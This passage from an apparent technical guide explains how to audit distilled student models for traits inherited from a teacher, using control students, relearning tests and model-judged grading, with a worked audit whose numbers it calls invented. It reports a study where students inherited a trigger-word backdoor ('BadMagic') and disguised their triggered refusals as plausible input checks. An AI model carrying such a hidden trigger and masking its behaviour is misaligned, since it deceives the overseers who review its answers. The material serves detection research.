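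Asking the student to reply with one letter might make it abandon its labels, but if it doesn't, that may only show that it no longer follows instructions. Changing the format of the question tests whether its ability depends on familiar wording. In the STIFLE experiments, students trained on written reasoning showed little sign of an animal preference until the researchers asked for reasoning in the test questions.

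A relearning test can reveal knowledge that is in the student's weights but doesn't affect its answers to any prompt, as in the earlier unlearning experiments. The test's result matters when people can download the weights and retrain the student, but not when they can only send headlines to a hosted classifier.

Some classifiers have 35 class outputs instead of a vocabulary, so no prompt can make them write text. To test one for inherited chemistry knowledge, the developer could attach a new output layer and train it on chemistry questions. The new layer might learn the answers itself, so the control student needs the same layer and training.

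### Grading answers in unexpected wording

A grader can miss an inherited behaviour if the student words it differently from the teacher. Mansurov and colleagues trained their backdoored teachers to refuse with one fixed sentence. They first used a standard score that counts a refusal only if it contains that exact sentence, and every student scored 0.0%. When GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was a refusal, the score reached 85.5% for one student trained on logits.

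The students had learned to refuse but paraphrased the refusal. Some said they couldn't help, some claimed not to understand the question, and others invented a problem with the trigger. One prompt asked for a database query and contained the trigger word "BadMagic". The student declined, saying the word wasn't valid in the query language. A reviewer could easily mistake that answer for a sensible check on the input.

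Mansurov and colleagues also measured how probable the original sentence was after a trigger. For the student family with the 85.5% result, the average log-probability per token rose from −3.20 in the untrained model to −0.58 after training on logits from ordinary questions. At −0.58 per token, a 20-token sentence has a probability of about one in 100,000, which explains why exact matching found nothing. Training on text alone also raised the average to −1.38, although those students refused no more often than the untrained model. Without a control for this measurement, it is unclear whether that rise reflects weak inheritance of the backdoor or just practice at answering questions.

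The judge seems reliable enough to establish that exact matching failed. On the teachers, which used the fixed sentence, the judge's score and the exact-match score differed by at most one percentage point. The judge also agreed with human labels on 49 of 50 sampled answers, though a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of around 10%. A developer testing a student for chemistry knowledge should likewise read a sample of its failed answers before concluding that it has none.

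### A worked audit

Suppose a developer trains an open base model to classify headlines, using explanations written by a general teacher model with knowledge of a hazardous subject. The developer also makes a copy of the teacher, suppresses its knowledge of the subject, and checks that it still explains headlines well. The developer then trains control students on the copy's explanations, with the same headlines and starting weights as the students trained on the original teacher's explanations. All the numbers in this audit are invented.

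Each teacher writes five separate sets of explanations, and the developer trains one student on each. Reusing one set with five training seeds would miss the variation from generating the data, which can be important. Nief and colleagues found in experiments on hidden preferences that the random seed used to generate the teacher's data mattered much more than the training seed.

The developer tests the models on headlines, general knowledge and 1,000 hazardous questions with four options, comparing the probabilities of the options to avoid the format problem. For the relearning test, the developer trains every model on the same hazardous text and counts the steps each one takes to score 60% on separate questions. The table gives averages for the students.

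| Model | Headline F1 | General test | Hazardous test | Steps to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.08 | 52.0% | 38.0% | 400 |
| Control students | 0.76 | 53.0% | 38.6% | 390 |
| Distilled students | 0.77 | 53.4% | 45.1% | 150 |
| Teacher | 1.00 | 82.0% | 75.0% | – |

The distilled students beat the controls by 6.5 points on the hazardous test but by only 0.4 points on general knowledge, so better test-taking is an unlikely explanation. The fraction of the gap recovered is 6.5/36.4, or 0.18. The five control scores range from 37.4% to 39.7%, and the five distilled scores from 43.6% to 46.5%. If the two teachers' explanations had equal effects, all five distilled students would beat all five controls with a probability of 1 in 252. The 6.5-point difference is also about four standard errors by the rule for paired benchmark scores, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain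 it.

The relearning result supports the same conclusion, but the distilled students might just learn faster in general. To check, the developer also trains all the models on an unrelated, harmless subject. If they all learn it at the same speed, the distilled students' advantage is specific to the hazardous subject.

Other results would have different explanations:

| Hazardous score: base, control, distilled | Steps to relearn: base, control, distilled | Most likely explanation |
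|---|---|---|
| 38%, 39%, 45% | 400, 390, 150 | Inheritance from the teacher |
| 45%, 45%, 45% | 150, 150, 150 | Knowledge the base model already had |
| 45%, 25%, 25% | 150, 160, 160 | The base model's knowledge, hidden by the new output format |
| 38%, 25%, 25% | 400, 410, 150 | Inheritance, hidden by the new output format |
| 38%, 43%, 43% | 400, 390, 390 | Neither; headline training probably improved test-taking |

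A developer who tested only the distilled students' answers would confuse several of these cases. A student that scored 45% could have inherited the knowledge from the teacher or already had it from the base model, and a student that scored 25% could have knowledge from either source that its answers don't reveal. If the base model already had the knowledge, the developer would need a different starting model. If the classifier had been pruned from the teacher, the pruned network before distillation would replace the base model in the table.

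The last case also requires checking that suppression worked. If it failed, the control teacher might have passed on the same hazardous knowledge, which would also give the two groups of students equal scores. The unchanged relearning speed makes this less likely. A rise of about 5 points on the general test would also suggest better test-taking.

The five control students could serve as the trait-free group for a word scan, but five is too few for a strict threshold. A sixth trait-free student would have a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding the highest of the five scores. With 30 trait-free students, as in Madl's test, the chance would be 1 in 31.

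A result close to zero also has a margin of error. If the distilled students had beaten the controls by 0.5 points on the hazardous test, with a margin of 3 points either way, the true difference could be as large as 3.5 points. The developer could then conclude only that the students had probably recovered less than about a tenth of the gap.
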